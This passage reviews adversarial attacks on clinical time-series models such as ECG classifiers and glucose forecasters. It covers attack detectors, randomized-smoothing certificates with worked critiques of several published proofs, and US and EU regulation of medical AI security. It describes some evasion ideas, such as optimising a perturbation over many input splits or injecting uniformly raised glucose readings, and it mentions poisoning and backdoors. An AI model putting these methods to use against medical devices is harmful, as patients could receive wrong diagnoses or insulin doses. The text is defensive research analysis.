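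An attack should not raise accuracy by 12 points. This may have happened because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The paper describes PGD but reports no results for it, and leaves black-box attacks to future work. Its results are therefore poor evidence that the network would resist an informed attacker.

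Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, left the classifier alone and compared three ways to detect attacked trials:

- **Uncertainty.** Switch off random parts of the network several times and measure how much its answer varies.
- **Distance from the class.** Measure how far the trial's features lie from the center of the nearest class, relative to the usual spread.
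- **Local dimensionality.** Compare the distances to the trial's nearest neighbors. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 1.7, while 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. Attacked trials should score higher.

The tests used three networks on error-related negativity and motor imagery tasks. For white-box PGD, the best detector for each network reached an AUC of 88% to 99.8%. A Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that changes the model's output, was harder to detect, with best AUCs of 72% to 92%. Its perturbations were about a tenth the size of FGSM's, and detectors trained on FGSM sometimes failed completely to detect it. On the error-related task, the uncertainty detector's AUC was 23% to 31%, so it usually rated the attacked trials as more normal than the clean ones.

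Black-box attacks were even harder to detect. Local dimensionality did best, with AUCs of 57% to 87%, while the other two detectors were mostly close to chance. This was partly because many of the black-box perturbations had failed to fool the classifier and left fewer traces.

Chen and Wu prematurely conclude that a classifier need not withstand strong white-box attacks, because a detector can recognize them. Their attacker knew the classifier but did not try to evade the detector, and a 2017 study they cite bypassed ten detection methods.

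### Detectors for forecasting models

A hospital that uses a forecasting model as an online service cannot retrain it, but it can check the inputs. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, designed such a check for large forecasting models that accept inputs of any length:

1. Split the input into shorter series, for example its odd-numbered and even-numbered readings.
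2. Forecast from each one.
3. Calculate the correlation between the forecasts.
4. Raise an alarm if it falls below a threshold set on clean data.

A perturbation designed for the whole input tends to lose its effect when half the readings are missing, so the forecasts made with and without those readings disagree. With TimeGPT and 480 hourly readings of transformer temperature, a check for this disagreement wrongly flagged one of 66 clean inputs and missed two of 66 attacked ones. Across three models and three energy datasets, it flagged 0% to 7.2% of clean inputs and missed 0% to 8.7% of attacks. It also caught nearly all white-box attacks on TimesFM, Google's forecasting model.

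None of the data were clinical. A glucose forecaster that runs every five minutes makes 288 forecasts a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would mean about four false alarms daily, and 7.2% would mean about 21.

Ma and colleagues call two of their tests adaptive, but neither attack was optimized against the check. In one test, they varied how they split the input, arguing that an attacker could not predict the choice. In the other, the attack changed only 40% of the readings. An informed attacker could optimize a perturbation to work on average over many possible splits, much as the ECG attack for live recordings used random time shifts. The check would probably also miss simple false data injection. If an attacker raises every glucose reading by 50 mg/dL, the odd and even readings give forecasts that are equally wrong and so still agree.

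Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, used TimesFM as a second detector behind a conventional one. The conventional detector predicts each measurement from a physical model of the system and raises an alarm when the errors are unusually large. TimesFM raises an alarm in the same way but predicts each measurement from recent ones, without a physical model. The researchers derived the most damaging attack that would stay below the conventional detector's threshold. In simulations of a weight on a spring and a 14-node power grid, the conventional detector missed this attack and TimesFM detected it.

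The attacker in these main tests did not know that the second detector existed. In a small further test, on the spring with one sensor, the attacker could query the second detector and tried to evade both detectors. The error the attacker could cause fell from 0.637 to 0.007. This is a better test than most of those above, but it covered only ten trials and gave the attacker only 20 rounds to improve the attack. TimesFM is public, so a real attacker could also compute its gradients.

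The detector may work less well for patients because TimesFM forecasts each measurement separately. Given only glucose readings, it would have no information about meals or insulin doses, so the detector could flag a real rise after dinner as an attack. Emre Tosun and colleagues found the same problem with a detector based on a model of the body.

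## Certified defenses

A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the model's answer. Tests with particular attacks, such as PGD, can't show this. Randomized smoothing, the most widely used certified defense, works with any classifier because its proof makes no assumptions about the classifier's design.

### Randomized smoothing

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, sets out the usual procedure, whose radius formula Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019:

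1. Make many copies of the recording, usually 100,000, and add fresh random noise to each. The noise on every sample follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and count its answers as votes.
3. Report the answer with the most votes.
4. Calculate a lower bound p on the winner's true share, meaning the share it would get from an unlimited number of copies.
5. Calculate the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

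Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. R is measured in the L2 norm. If p is one half or less, there is no guarantee.

The lower bound in step 4 accounts for sampling error. If the model classifies 90,300 of 100,000 copies as "normal", the true share is at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence. If it classifies 903 of 1,000 copies as "normal", the bound is only about 0.87. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for 100,000 copies and 0.28 for 1,000.

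The formula assumes all remaining votes go to a single rival. *Position* (2025) gives a version that also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's share, which can enlarge the radius. If two rivals split the remaining 10% equally, R rises from 0.32 to about 0.37.

The guarantee applies to the voting procedure, and the original classifier remains as easy to fool as before. The guarantee also covers only whether the answer can change, so a wrong answer can have a large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of recordings classified correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

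### Why the proof holds

If an attacker shifts a recording by a perturbation δ, adding noise to the original and altered recordings produces two overlapping distributions of noisy copies. If the classifier labels 90% of the original's noisy copies "normal", the proof requires finding the smallest share of the altered recording's copies that the classifier could label "normal".

The defender doesn't know which copies make up the 90%, so the proof assumes the worst case, that they are the copies that become rarest when the cloud moves. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) bases this step on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. The lemma ranks all possible copies by how much more likely they are in the altered cloud than in the original, and the worst classifier answers "normal" only on the lowest-ranked 90%.

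With bell-curve noise, this ranking depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of δ. The problem therefore shrinks from 9,000 dimensions to one. Along that direction, the worst classifier answers "normal" up to a cutoff of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), or 0.32 in the example, and gives another answer beyond it. Moving the cloud by a distance ‖δ‖, the L2 size of the perturbation, leaves "normal" with a share of

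Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

| L2 size of the perturbation | Lowest possible share for "normal" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 38% |

"Normal" keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is below R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). No one can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because a simple linear detector with the same vote share could have exactly this cutoff.

### The radius on a 30-second ECG

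If an ECG is scaled so that a QRS spike of 1,000 microvolts has a height of 1, the usual attack limit of 10 microvolts becomes 0.01. A change of 0.01 to all 9,000 samples has an L2 size of 0.95, about three times the certified radius of 0.32, so the certificate does not cover it. The certificate does cover a change of 0.01 to about 1,000 samples, or 3.4 seconds of the recording. If every sample changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of up to about 0.0034, or 3.4 microvolts.

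A defender could try to enlarge the radius with a more decisive vote. At σ = 0.25, covering the full perturbation requires a vote share of about 0.99993. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound on the share reaches that value only if every copy votes the same way. A single dissenting vote reduces the radius to 0.93, which is slightly too small.

More noise also enlarges the radius. With σ = 0.75 and a share of 0.9, R is 0.96 and the certificate covers the attack. But the noise then has a standard deviation three quarters of the QRS spike's height and far more than a P wave's. A network can average out some of this noise but has trouble keeping 90% of the votes. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy inputs, so developers train them on noisy data first.

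Voráček considers the computing time the method's main weakness. Many recordings don't need 100,000 votes, since ten scattered votes may already show that no useful radius is possible. But repeatedly checking the count and stopping when the result looks clear would invalidate the 99.9% confidence, because each check is another chance of a wrong result. Voráček's procedure recalculates the bound only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and gives each check part of the total risk of error. Of a total risk of 0.001, the check at 2 copies gets a half, the one at 4 copies a sixth and the one at 8 copies a twelfth. These fractions never add up to more than one, so the procedure can stop at any check and keep the 99.9% confidence.

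Whether smoothing is too slow for real-time clinical monitoring, as Jia and Liao believe, depends on the device. A bedside ECG alarm has seconds to react, while a glucose app has five minutes between readings.

### One network with several masks

Making the network's outputs vary less under noise also enlarges the radius. Suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by 1 point on average, and the noise makes this lead vary with a standard deviation of 1. The class then wins 84% of the votes. If the standard deviation falls to 0.7, the class wins 92%, and the radius for smoothing noise of σ = 0.4 grows from 0.40 to 0.57. Averaging several networks reduces the variation, but requires training each of them.

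Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, trained a single network on series with added noise and a random tenth of each series set to zero. For certification, they drew five such masks once and kept them fixed, because the proof requires a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input. The network processes each noisy copy of the input under all five masks, and the average output determines that copy's vote.

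Certifying one series with 1,000 noisy copies takes 5,000 runs of the network. Training took about as long as for one ordinary network. The table gives accuracy and average certified radius for a convolutional network at σ = 0.4.

| Dataset | One network | Five networks | One network, five masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sensor readings | 59.5%, 0.24 | 61.7%, 0.36 | 58.5%, 0.53 |
| Movement data (CricketX) | 83.1%, 0.81 | 84.6%, 0.86 | 84.4%, 0.86 |
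| Simulated shapes (CBF) | 100%, 0.98 | 100%, 0.98 | 99.9%, 0.98 |
| Simulated control charts | 99.7%, 0.90 | 99.7%, 0.91 | 84.0%, 0.81 |

The masks more than doubled the radius on the chlorine data but lowered both figures on the simulated control charts. They also lowered accuracy in every test of a network with recurrent layers on the three movement datasets. Dong and colleagues attribute this to how such networks depend on each value in the sequence.

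The average certified radius is a poor guide on its own. On CricketX at σ = 0.1, a single network had an average radius of 0.230 and an accuracy of 82.3%. If wrong answers had counted as zero, the average could hardly have exceeded 0.20, so the averages apparently don't penalize errors. On the chlorine data, raising σ from 0.1 to 1.6 increased the single network's average radius from 0.14 to 3.23 but reduced its accuracy from 82% to 55%. The network may have come close to giving every series the same answer, which would make a classifier impossible to fool.

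Dong and colleagues also attacked the models at σ = 0.4 using PGD with an L2 budget. On the chlorine data, attacks with a budget of 0.25 fooled the unprotected network 98% of the time, the smoothed one 55% and the masked one 24%. At a budget of 1.0, they fooled the masked network 84% of the time. On CricketX at that budget, the masked network did no better than the smoothed one, with attacks succeeding 33% and 32% of the time, respectively. None of the six datasets was clinical.

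### Certificates for forecasts

A certificate for a forecast can only limit how far the forecast moves when the input is perturbed, because there is no majority answer to preserve. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) proved such a limit in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* for models that predict a distribution of possible futures. Their method adds noise to the past readings, draws one possible future from the model, and repeats this with fresh noise to build up the distribution.

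They measure the shift in the forecast by the average gap between matching quantiles, such as the old median and the new one. This is also a Wasserstein distance, but it compares predicted values at one time step instead of moving material along the time axis. For a very small perturbation δ, the shift at each forecast step is at most

‖δ‖₂ · (1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G(r))) dr

where G is the smoothed forecast's distribution function and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. If the forecast is itself a bell curve with standard deviation s, the integral equals s, so the limit is ‖δ‖₂ · s/σ.

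If a glucose forecast has a standard deviation of 20 mg/dL and the smoothing noise is 10 mg/dL, the forecast can shift by at most 2 mg/dL for each 1 mg/dL of L2 perturbation. If the standard deviation stays the same as the input changes, raising one past reading by 5 mg/dL shifts the forecast by at most 10 mg/dL, and raising 12 readings by 5 mg/dL each shifts it by at most 35 mg/dL. Even a 10 mg/dL shift could move the median across the threshold for low glucose. Yoon and colleagues also prove that the shift per unit of perturbation has a fixed limit for perturbations of any size, provided the model's means and variances stay within bounds.

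A second guarantee covers false readings that arrive after the first forecast. The method adds noise only to the new readings and to the model's earlier predictions, which the model uses as inputs for later steps. Later forecasts move by at most a fixed multiple of the gap between the new reading and the earlier forecast for that moment. If a false glucose reading is 160 and the model had forecast 95, the gap is 65, so the guarantee still applies but allows a large shift. Limiting these shifts also slows the model's response to a genuine rise after a meal.

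The experiments measured forecast errors under attack on non-clinical series such as exchange rates, traffic and electricity. Smoothing usually reduced the errors under moderate and strong attacks and sometimes increased them slightly under weak ones. Training on noisy data, which carries no guarantee, reduced errors at every attack strength, and adding smoothing reduced them further in some cases. In the main attack tests, the smoothing noise had a standard deviation of half of each reading, which would be 75 mg/dL for a glucose level of 150 mg/dL.

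### Certificates based on statistical features

An L2 radius, like an L2 attack budget, treats a slightly late heartbeat as a large change. Three research groups have therefore looked for certificates that use other measures of similarity.

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, measure the similarity of time series by summary statistics such as the mean and standard deviation. Their procedure adds two kinds of noise to a series, one centered on zero and one shifted by a constant in each channel. It then calculates the largest shift, δ, for which the winning class is sure not to change. They conclude that the classifier gives the same answer to every series whose channel means are within δ of the original's.

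A useful classifier cannot have the claimed guarantee. A heartbeat recorded as 0, 5, 0, 0 and a flat line at 1.25 have the same mean, so the classifier would have to give both the same answer. The theorem covers only a constant shift of a whole channel, which ECG filters largely remove anyway.

The printed formula also divides by the noise variance, so more noise gives a smaller radius. In the earlier bound that Belkhouja and Doppa build on, which Dong and colleagues also use, the radius grows with the noise. The earlier bound is the plausible one, since wider noise distributions overlap more and are harder to tell apart. The procedure also uses the raw vote shares instead of a lower bound on them. The reported certified accuracies, such as about 28% at a mean shift of 1 on phone motion data, are therefore not reliable guarantees.

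### Certificates for warped series

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first certificate for dynamic time warping, a distance measure that allows for small delays between two series. The certificate applies to anomaly detectors, and the paper leaves classifiers to future work. The method takes the median of the detector's anomaly score over 1,000 noisy copies of the input, which gives an L2 radius r within which the detector's decision cannot change. It then converts r into a warping radius.

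The conversion uses an envelope, a band around the series that, at each time step, spans the values within a few steps. A series that stays inside the envelope might be only a warped copy of the original. Let Δᵢ be the furthest that sample i can move without leaving the envelope, and let E be the square root of the sum of the Δᵢ². The warping radius is zero unless r is larger than E.

This condition is hard for an ECG to meet. For the seven-sample heartbeat 0, 0, 1, 5, 1, 0, 0, scaled to a height of 1, with an envelope of one time step on each side, E is 1.4. That is more than four times the radius of 0.32 from the earlier example, so the certificate would guarantee nothing.

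When r is larger than E, the published radius is

√(M² + r² − E²) − M

where M is the largest Δᵢ. This appears to be too generous. Consider 100 readings that alternate between 0 and 1, with an envelope of one step. Every Δᵢ is 1, so M is 1 and E is 10. If r is 10.9, the formula gives a warping radius of about 3.5. Now replace the series with 1.1, −0.1, 1.1, −0.1 and so on. Its L2 distance from the original is 11, outside the protected range, but its warping distance is only about 1.8, because each value nearly matches its neighbor in the original. The detector could therefore change its decision inside the certified radius. The same argument does support a radius of r − E, which is 0.9 here.

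The average warping radii that Liu and colleagues report, from 0.011 to 0.351 at σ = 0.5, may therefore be too large. The smoothed detector did well in their attack tests, which don't depend on the formula. On one dataset, a warping attack lowered an unprotected detector's F1 score from 0.68 to 0.08, while the smoothed detector scored 0.95 under attack. On credit-card data, however, one smoothed detector was almost useless, with an F1 score of 0.003, even though it had a nonzero radius for 99.9% of inputs.

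Wang and colleagues built an ECG attack limited by Wasserstein distance along the time axis, and also tried a matching smoothing-based certificate from image research. The certified radius was below 0.01 for every test recording. At attack distances beyond about 0.06, smoothing corrected few of the altered recordings. The team estimated the class probabilities from 100 noisy copies without a lower bound, which makes even these small radii less certain.

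### Whether CPR proves anything

Jia and Liao's CPR, from December 2025, is meant to avoid the extra computation that smoothing requires on ECGs. They write that it matches the certified robustness of randomized smoothing while running the network only once per recording. One encoder in the network encodes the heartbeat's P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and a second encodes the rest of the signal. Training keeps the two encodings separate, so that changes between the waves should not affect the diagnosis.

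The comparison rests on F1 scores for 12-lead ECGs.

| Defense | No attack | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the same attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

CPR and smoothing scored the same under one attack, but Jia and Liao report no certified radius or certified accuracy for either method. Smoothing's score fell by 0.17, so its certificates, whatever their size, failed to protect many of the recordings from this attack. A stronger attack could lower CPR's score further, and the comparison gives no limit on how much.

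The paper's appendix contains a proof of a much narrower claim, which covers a linear encoder and perturbations that leave the P, QRS and T waves unchanged. The smooth attack can also alter these waves, and CPR's encoder is not linear.

The proof also has a gap. Training penalizes reconstruction errors only on the waves, and Jia and Liao infer that the encoder gains nothing by using samples outside them. But those samples can help rebuild the waves because neighboring ECG samples are similar. Suppose a linear encoder rebuilds one wave sample from itself and a background sample, both scaled to unit variance, with a correlation of 0.9. Under a penalty of 0.1 on the squared weights, the best weights are about 0.73 for the wave sample and 0.23 for the background sample, so a change to the background would still alter the encoder's output. CPR may be a useful, fast defense, but it is not certified.

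### Attacks outside the certified radius

The SCAR attack on ECGs uses large, slow waves that are far outside the certified radii in these examples. A sine wave 100 microvolts high over a 30-second recording has an L2 size of about 6.7 on the scale used above, 21 times the radius of 0.32. A classifier certified at a radius that large might miss real heart attacks, because such waves can imitate them.

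Large false glucose readings pose the same problem. At a vote share of 0.9, smoothing would need noise with a standard deviation of about 55 mg/dL to certify one reading against a change from 90 to 160 mg/dL. A model that gave the same answer at both levels would be useless for dosing insulin. The forecasting guarantees also cover only one set of inputs at a time and do not account for how a wrong dose affects later readings.

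Poisoned training data also defeats these certificates. Smoothing guarantees that a trained model's answer is stable, but a model with a backdoor can give a stable wrong answer. If the trigger makes it label atrial fibrillation as normal on 99% of noisy copies of a recording, the wrong label receives a large certified radius. The proofs cover only changes to the waveform, so they don't apply to attacks that reorder genuine heartbeats, such as the one on adaptive ECG monitors.

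All the certificates above were tested on research datasets. Ahmad, Ben Ammar and Ibrahim (2026), in *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, reviewed 79 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 and found little emphasis on mathematical guarantees or verifying robustness. Their search terms included robustness and uncertainty, so the sample probably favors studies that address these topics. The review covers published research, not medical products, so it does not show whether any manufacturer has calculated a certified radius for a model in clinical use.

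## What regulators, manufacturers and hospitals do about the threat

Regulators in the United States and the European Union now name data poisoning and adversarial examples as threats to medical AI. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the only binding rule described here that names them, will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The main evidence about manufacturers is a review of 20 products, all authorized before the current US security law took effect. The hospital incidents that regulators cite mostly involve ransomware, which is meant to be noticed.

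### US law and the FDA's advice

The binding part of US law is short. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered "cyber devices" since March 29, 2023. These are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. A company that applies to sell one must:

- submit a plan for dealing with security flaws found after the product is on sale
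- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure
- supply a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the device's software components

Failing to maintain the security processes is a prohibited act. None of these requirements is specific to machine learning.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives manufacturers nonbinding recommendations for meeting cybersecurity requirements. Its security objectives, such as authenticity and confidentiality, expressly apply to devices that contain AI. The agency issued this version on February 3, 2026. According to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, the FDA used its "Level 2" procedure for minor changes, partly to bring the text into line with a new quality-management rule.

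The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay data. It also asks them to consider adding protection beneath Bluetooth, in case the Bluetooth protocol has a flaw. For example, a glucose sensor could cryptographically sign every reading so that the app would reject any value changed on the way. This would stop the sensor-link attack that Elnawawy and colleagues simulated against a glucose forecaster, whatever the size of the change.

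A digital signature protects data only after the device has signed them, so it would not detect the adversarial beats of Ono and colleagues, which entered the ECG signal before it reached the recorder. Malware on a phone could also change readings after the app had checked them.

The FDA expects manufacturers to put more effort into security when the risk is greater. Its example is a thermometer, which needs few security controls on its own but many more as part of a safety-critical control loop. The same applies to a glucose sensor when a patient connects it to an insulin pump.

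### The AI draft and the AAMI report

The FDA document that deals directly with attacks on models is still a draft. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) appeared in January 2025. The law firm Faegre Drinker lists the risks that it asks makers of cyber devices to address:

- data poisoning
- model inversion or theft
- model evasion
- data leakage
- overfitting
- model bias
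- performance drift

Another law firm, Hunton, describes model inversion and theft in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* as ways to infer details, for example about the model or its training data. Overfitting, bias and drift are security threats only when someone causes them on purpose, for example by poisoning the training data. They often arise without an attacker. An ECG model's accuracy can drift because a hospital starts to treat older patients.

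The FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* lists priorities on the A-list and guidance to publish "as resources permit" on the B-list. Taylor (2026) reported on October 2, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. On October 22, Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells security services to device makers, still described the document as a draft for comment whose proposals were not yet requirements.

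The FDA's draft guidance already seems to affect manufacturers. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports a dramatic increase in the number of security questions that the FDA asks about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning and control of the data. The FDA also asks about products that do not connect to the internet, such as those with a single USB port, which often surprises their makers. The report gives one firm's impression, without a count, and the firm earns money by advising on such submissions. Still, it suggests that reviewers ask about poisoning even though no final guidance tells them to. The firm's examples do not include evasion attacks, the subject of most adversarial research on ECGs and EEGs.

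The other recent document is *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (CR515:2025), from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical equipment. It covers threats that arise during data collection, product design, use and maintenance, but leaves out the security risks that all medical devices share. AAMI wrote it as a consensus report, which is shorter than its usual technical documents, because it considered the matter urgent.

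The FDA added the report to its list of recognized standards, effective February 19, 2026, as Arnett reported in *24x7*, a magazine for hospital equipment managers. Recognition lets a manufacturer cite the report in an application, but nobody has to follow it.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to high-risk AI systems. Its fourth paragraph covers errors and faults, and its fifth covers attacks. The fifth requires technical solutions to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data, attacks on pretrained components and inputs designed to make the model err. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this part of the Act turns general ethical principles into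 binding requirements.

Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness and sets no perturbation budget, attack success rate or certified radius, which leaves manufacturers a lot of discretion. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so the rule's practical meaning will depend largely on technical standards.

Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, moved the start date for AI in medical devices and other regulated products back a year, to August 2, 2028. A device already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterward. An ECG classifier sold in 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without meeting Article 15. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if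 their design doesn't change, and this deadline might apply to some equipment in public hospitals.

The rule covers medical AI only if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does in the EU. It could change again before 2028. The EU has given the European Commission the power to limit particular duties where device law already provides equal protection. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make the medical device rules the main framework for such products.

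Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which describes someone who intercepts a Bluetooth link. The phrase fits hospital staff less well, because they have permission to handle the equipment, but Ono and colleagues consider them the most likely attackers. The article's later sentence on data poisoning and adversarial examples does not mention third parties, so a court or standards body could read it as covering insiders too.

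| Rule or document | Threats covered | Status for device makers |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B, United States | Cyber threats in general | Binding since March 2023 for devices that can connect to the internet |
| FDA security guidance, February 2026 | Cyber threats in general, including altered and replayed data | Final, but only advice |
| FDA draft on AI devices, January 2025 | Poisoning, evasion and five other AI risks | Draft, and only advice once final |
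| AAMI report CR515:2025 | Threats unique to machine learning | Voluntary, recognized by the FDA since February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality | Binding from August 2028 for new or significantly changed devices |

This is consistent with Abtahi's observation that current device rules do not specifically require tests for poisoning.

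### Security in 20 device filings

Elnawawy and colleagues examined what manufacturers had told the FDA about security. They hand-picked 20 devices from the agency's late-2022 list of 521 AI-enabled devices. The selection covered 13 of the list's 15 medical specialties and included hospital and home products, as well as stand-alone software and software sold with its own hardware. For each device, the researchers read the public summary of the manufacturer's application and, where that was not enough, the manufacturer's website. They then searched for published attacks on the device's type of algorithm and for known flaws in the sensors, cameras and communication links that work with it.

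By the paper's own table, 11 of the 20 devices had no risk-assessment guideline at all. Eight of the 20 read physiological signals or vital signs:

| Device | Function | Security guideline or statement found | Worst outcome of an error, in the researchers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CardioLogs | Detects arrhythmias in ECGs | Mentions the need to secure cloud software | Wrong treatment, possibly fatal |
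| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing by camera | FDA cybersecurity guidance | Wrong treatment |
| WellDoc BlueStar | Helps patients manage diabetes | FDA cybersecurity guidance | Wrong diagnosis |
| d-Nav | Predicts insulin doses | FDA cybersecurity guidance | Wrong treatment, possibly fatal |
| One Drop | Helps patients manage diabetes at home | None | Wrong treatment, possibly fatal |
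| BrainScope TBI | Assesses brain injuries | None | Wrong treatment, possibly fatal |
| NuVasive Pulse | Monitors nerves during spinal surgery | None | Mistake in surgery, possibly fatal |
| Air Next | Measures breathing capacity | None | Wrong diagnosis |

Elnawawy and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the manufacturers either gave no information about their security assessment or used an inadequate method. Another 5% used a proprietary method that outsiders cannot judge, and 12% used existing techniques, which the researchers consider insufficient for connected AI devices. These shares are hard to match to the table, because 12% of 20 manufacturers would be 2.4, and four of the 20 devices followed the FDA's cybersecurity guidance. The 80% must also include several manufacturers that named a method, so it depends on what the researchers accept as adequate.

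An empty entry also doesn't prove that a manufacturer skipped security evaluation. The researchers write that many manufacturers, such as NuVasive, performed none, but a public summary is a short extract from a longer, confidential application, and a manufacturer could have evaluated security without mentioning it there. The number of empty entries is therefore an upper limit on how many manufacturers did no evaluation.

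The evidence that the models themselves are vulnerable is even weaker. The researchers guessed which algorithm six of the devices use, and some of the published attacks they matched to a device involve a different kind of data. For instance, BlueStar processes numbers, but its entry cites an attack on a classifier that detects eye disease in photographs. The entry for One Drop, which reports glucose, cites the study in which Levy-Loboda and colleagues manipulated insulin doses.

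The most convincing finding is that a careful assessment of one product can miss the easiest way to attack it. The developers of IDx-DR, which detects eye disease caused by diabetes, assessed their software for data tampering, malware and other threats, but did not assess the camera that supplies its images. The camera came with a computer running Windows 7, which has known security flaws, and medical devices rarely receive routine updates. An attacker who controlled the computer could alter an image before IDx-DR received it.

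The FDA has since dealt with much of this criticism, at least on paper. The older filings cited guidance from 2014, which, according to Elnawawy and colleagues, focused on communication between devices and IT networks. The 2026 version also covers devices without a network connection and recommends that manufacturers assess each device as part of the larger system it operates in. The FDA also reviewed many of the devices now on the market under section 524B, but none of the 20.

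The review's 20 devices are 1.4% of the 1,451 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorized by the end of 2025. That total, which includes a record 295 authorized in 2025, comes from *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026), a Grayde ai press release advertising a guide to FDA applications, but it is easy to check against the agency's public list. By that count, the FDA has added about 930 devices to the list since the researchers used it. Repeating the review on applications submitted after March 2023 would show whether the law has changed what manufacturers disclose.

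The FDA's list does not include every model that a hospital uses. The agency compiles it from public information, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Some software that advises a clinician about diagnosis or treatment is not legally a device if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Some models that use patient records could qualify for this exception, and section 524B and the FDA's guidance would then not apply to them. Software that analyzes a waveform such as an ECG does not qualify.

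### Hospitals and patients at home

The FDA says that manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients share responsibility for device security. Hospitals can isolate monitors on a separate network, install updates and control who touches the equipment. They usually cannot inspect a classifier's parameters or retrain it, so they depend on information from the manufacturer. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to describe a device's communication interfaces, third-party software and secure settings in its labeling. Arnett suggests that hospital equipment managers could also ask about CR515 when buying a device or negotiating support for it.

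The software inventory that section 524B requires could help hospitals identify models exposed to attacks like SW-ProxyCE, which works on private EEG models because their developers started from a public encoder. The inventory would have to list that encoder, not just conventional software.

Patients at home have less protection. Elnawawy and colleagues expect hospitals to spend more on security than individual patients can, and no manufacturer can know in advance which other companies' products a patient will connect to its own.

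Some hospital monitors have had basic security faults unrelated to machine learning. In January 2025, the FDA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as ECG, heart rate and blood oxygen. The device could send patient data to an outside internet address and accept files from it, which could let someone change how the monitor works. CISA called this function a backdoor, meaning a hidden entrance to software rather than a trigger planted through poisoned training data. The FDA told people who relied on the monitor's remote features to unplug it and stop using it, and said it knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths.

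An intruder who can change what a patient monitor displays would not need an adversarial example, because they could show a normal heart rhythm for a patient whose heart is failing. If the hospital also feeds the monitor's data to a model that predicts deterioration, the nurse and the model receive the same false values.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

The incidents that the FDA cites in its 2026 guidance shut equipment down. The WannaCry ransomware affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack forced a German hospital to divert patients. These attacks can harm patients by delaying care, but the victims notice them immediately. An attack on a clinical time-series model would instead leave the equipment running but make its output wrong.

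In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real attack on a blood glucose management system, but that security breaches in other devices, such as pacemakers, had been reported. However, the headline of the news article they cite for this is about a hacking risk that led to the recall of 500,000 pacemakers, not an attack on a patient. They also mention former US vice president Dick Cheney, who revealed in 2013 that he had had his pacemaker's wireless function turned off because he feared an assassin could use it. In both cases, manufacturers or patients took the threat of tampering seriously enough to act before any known harm.

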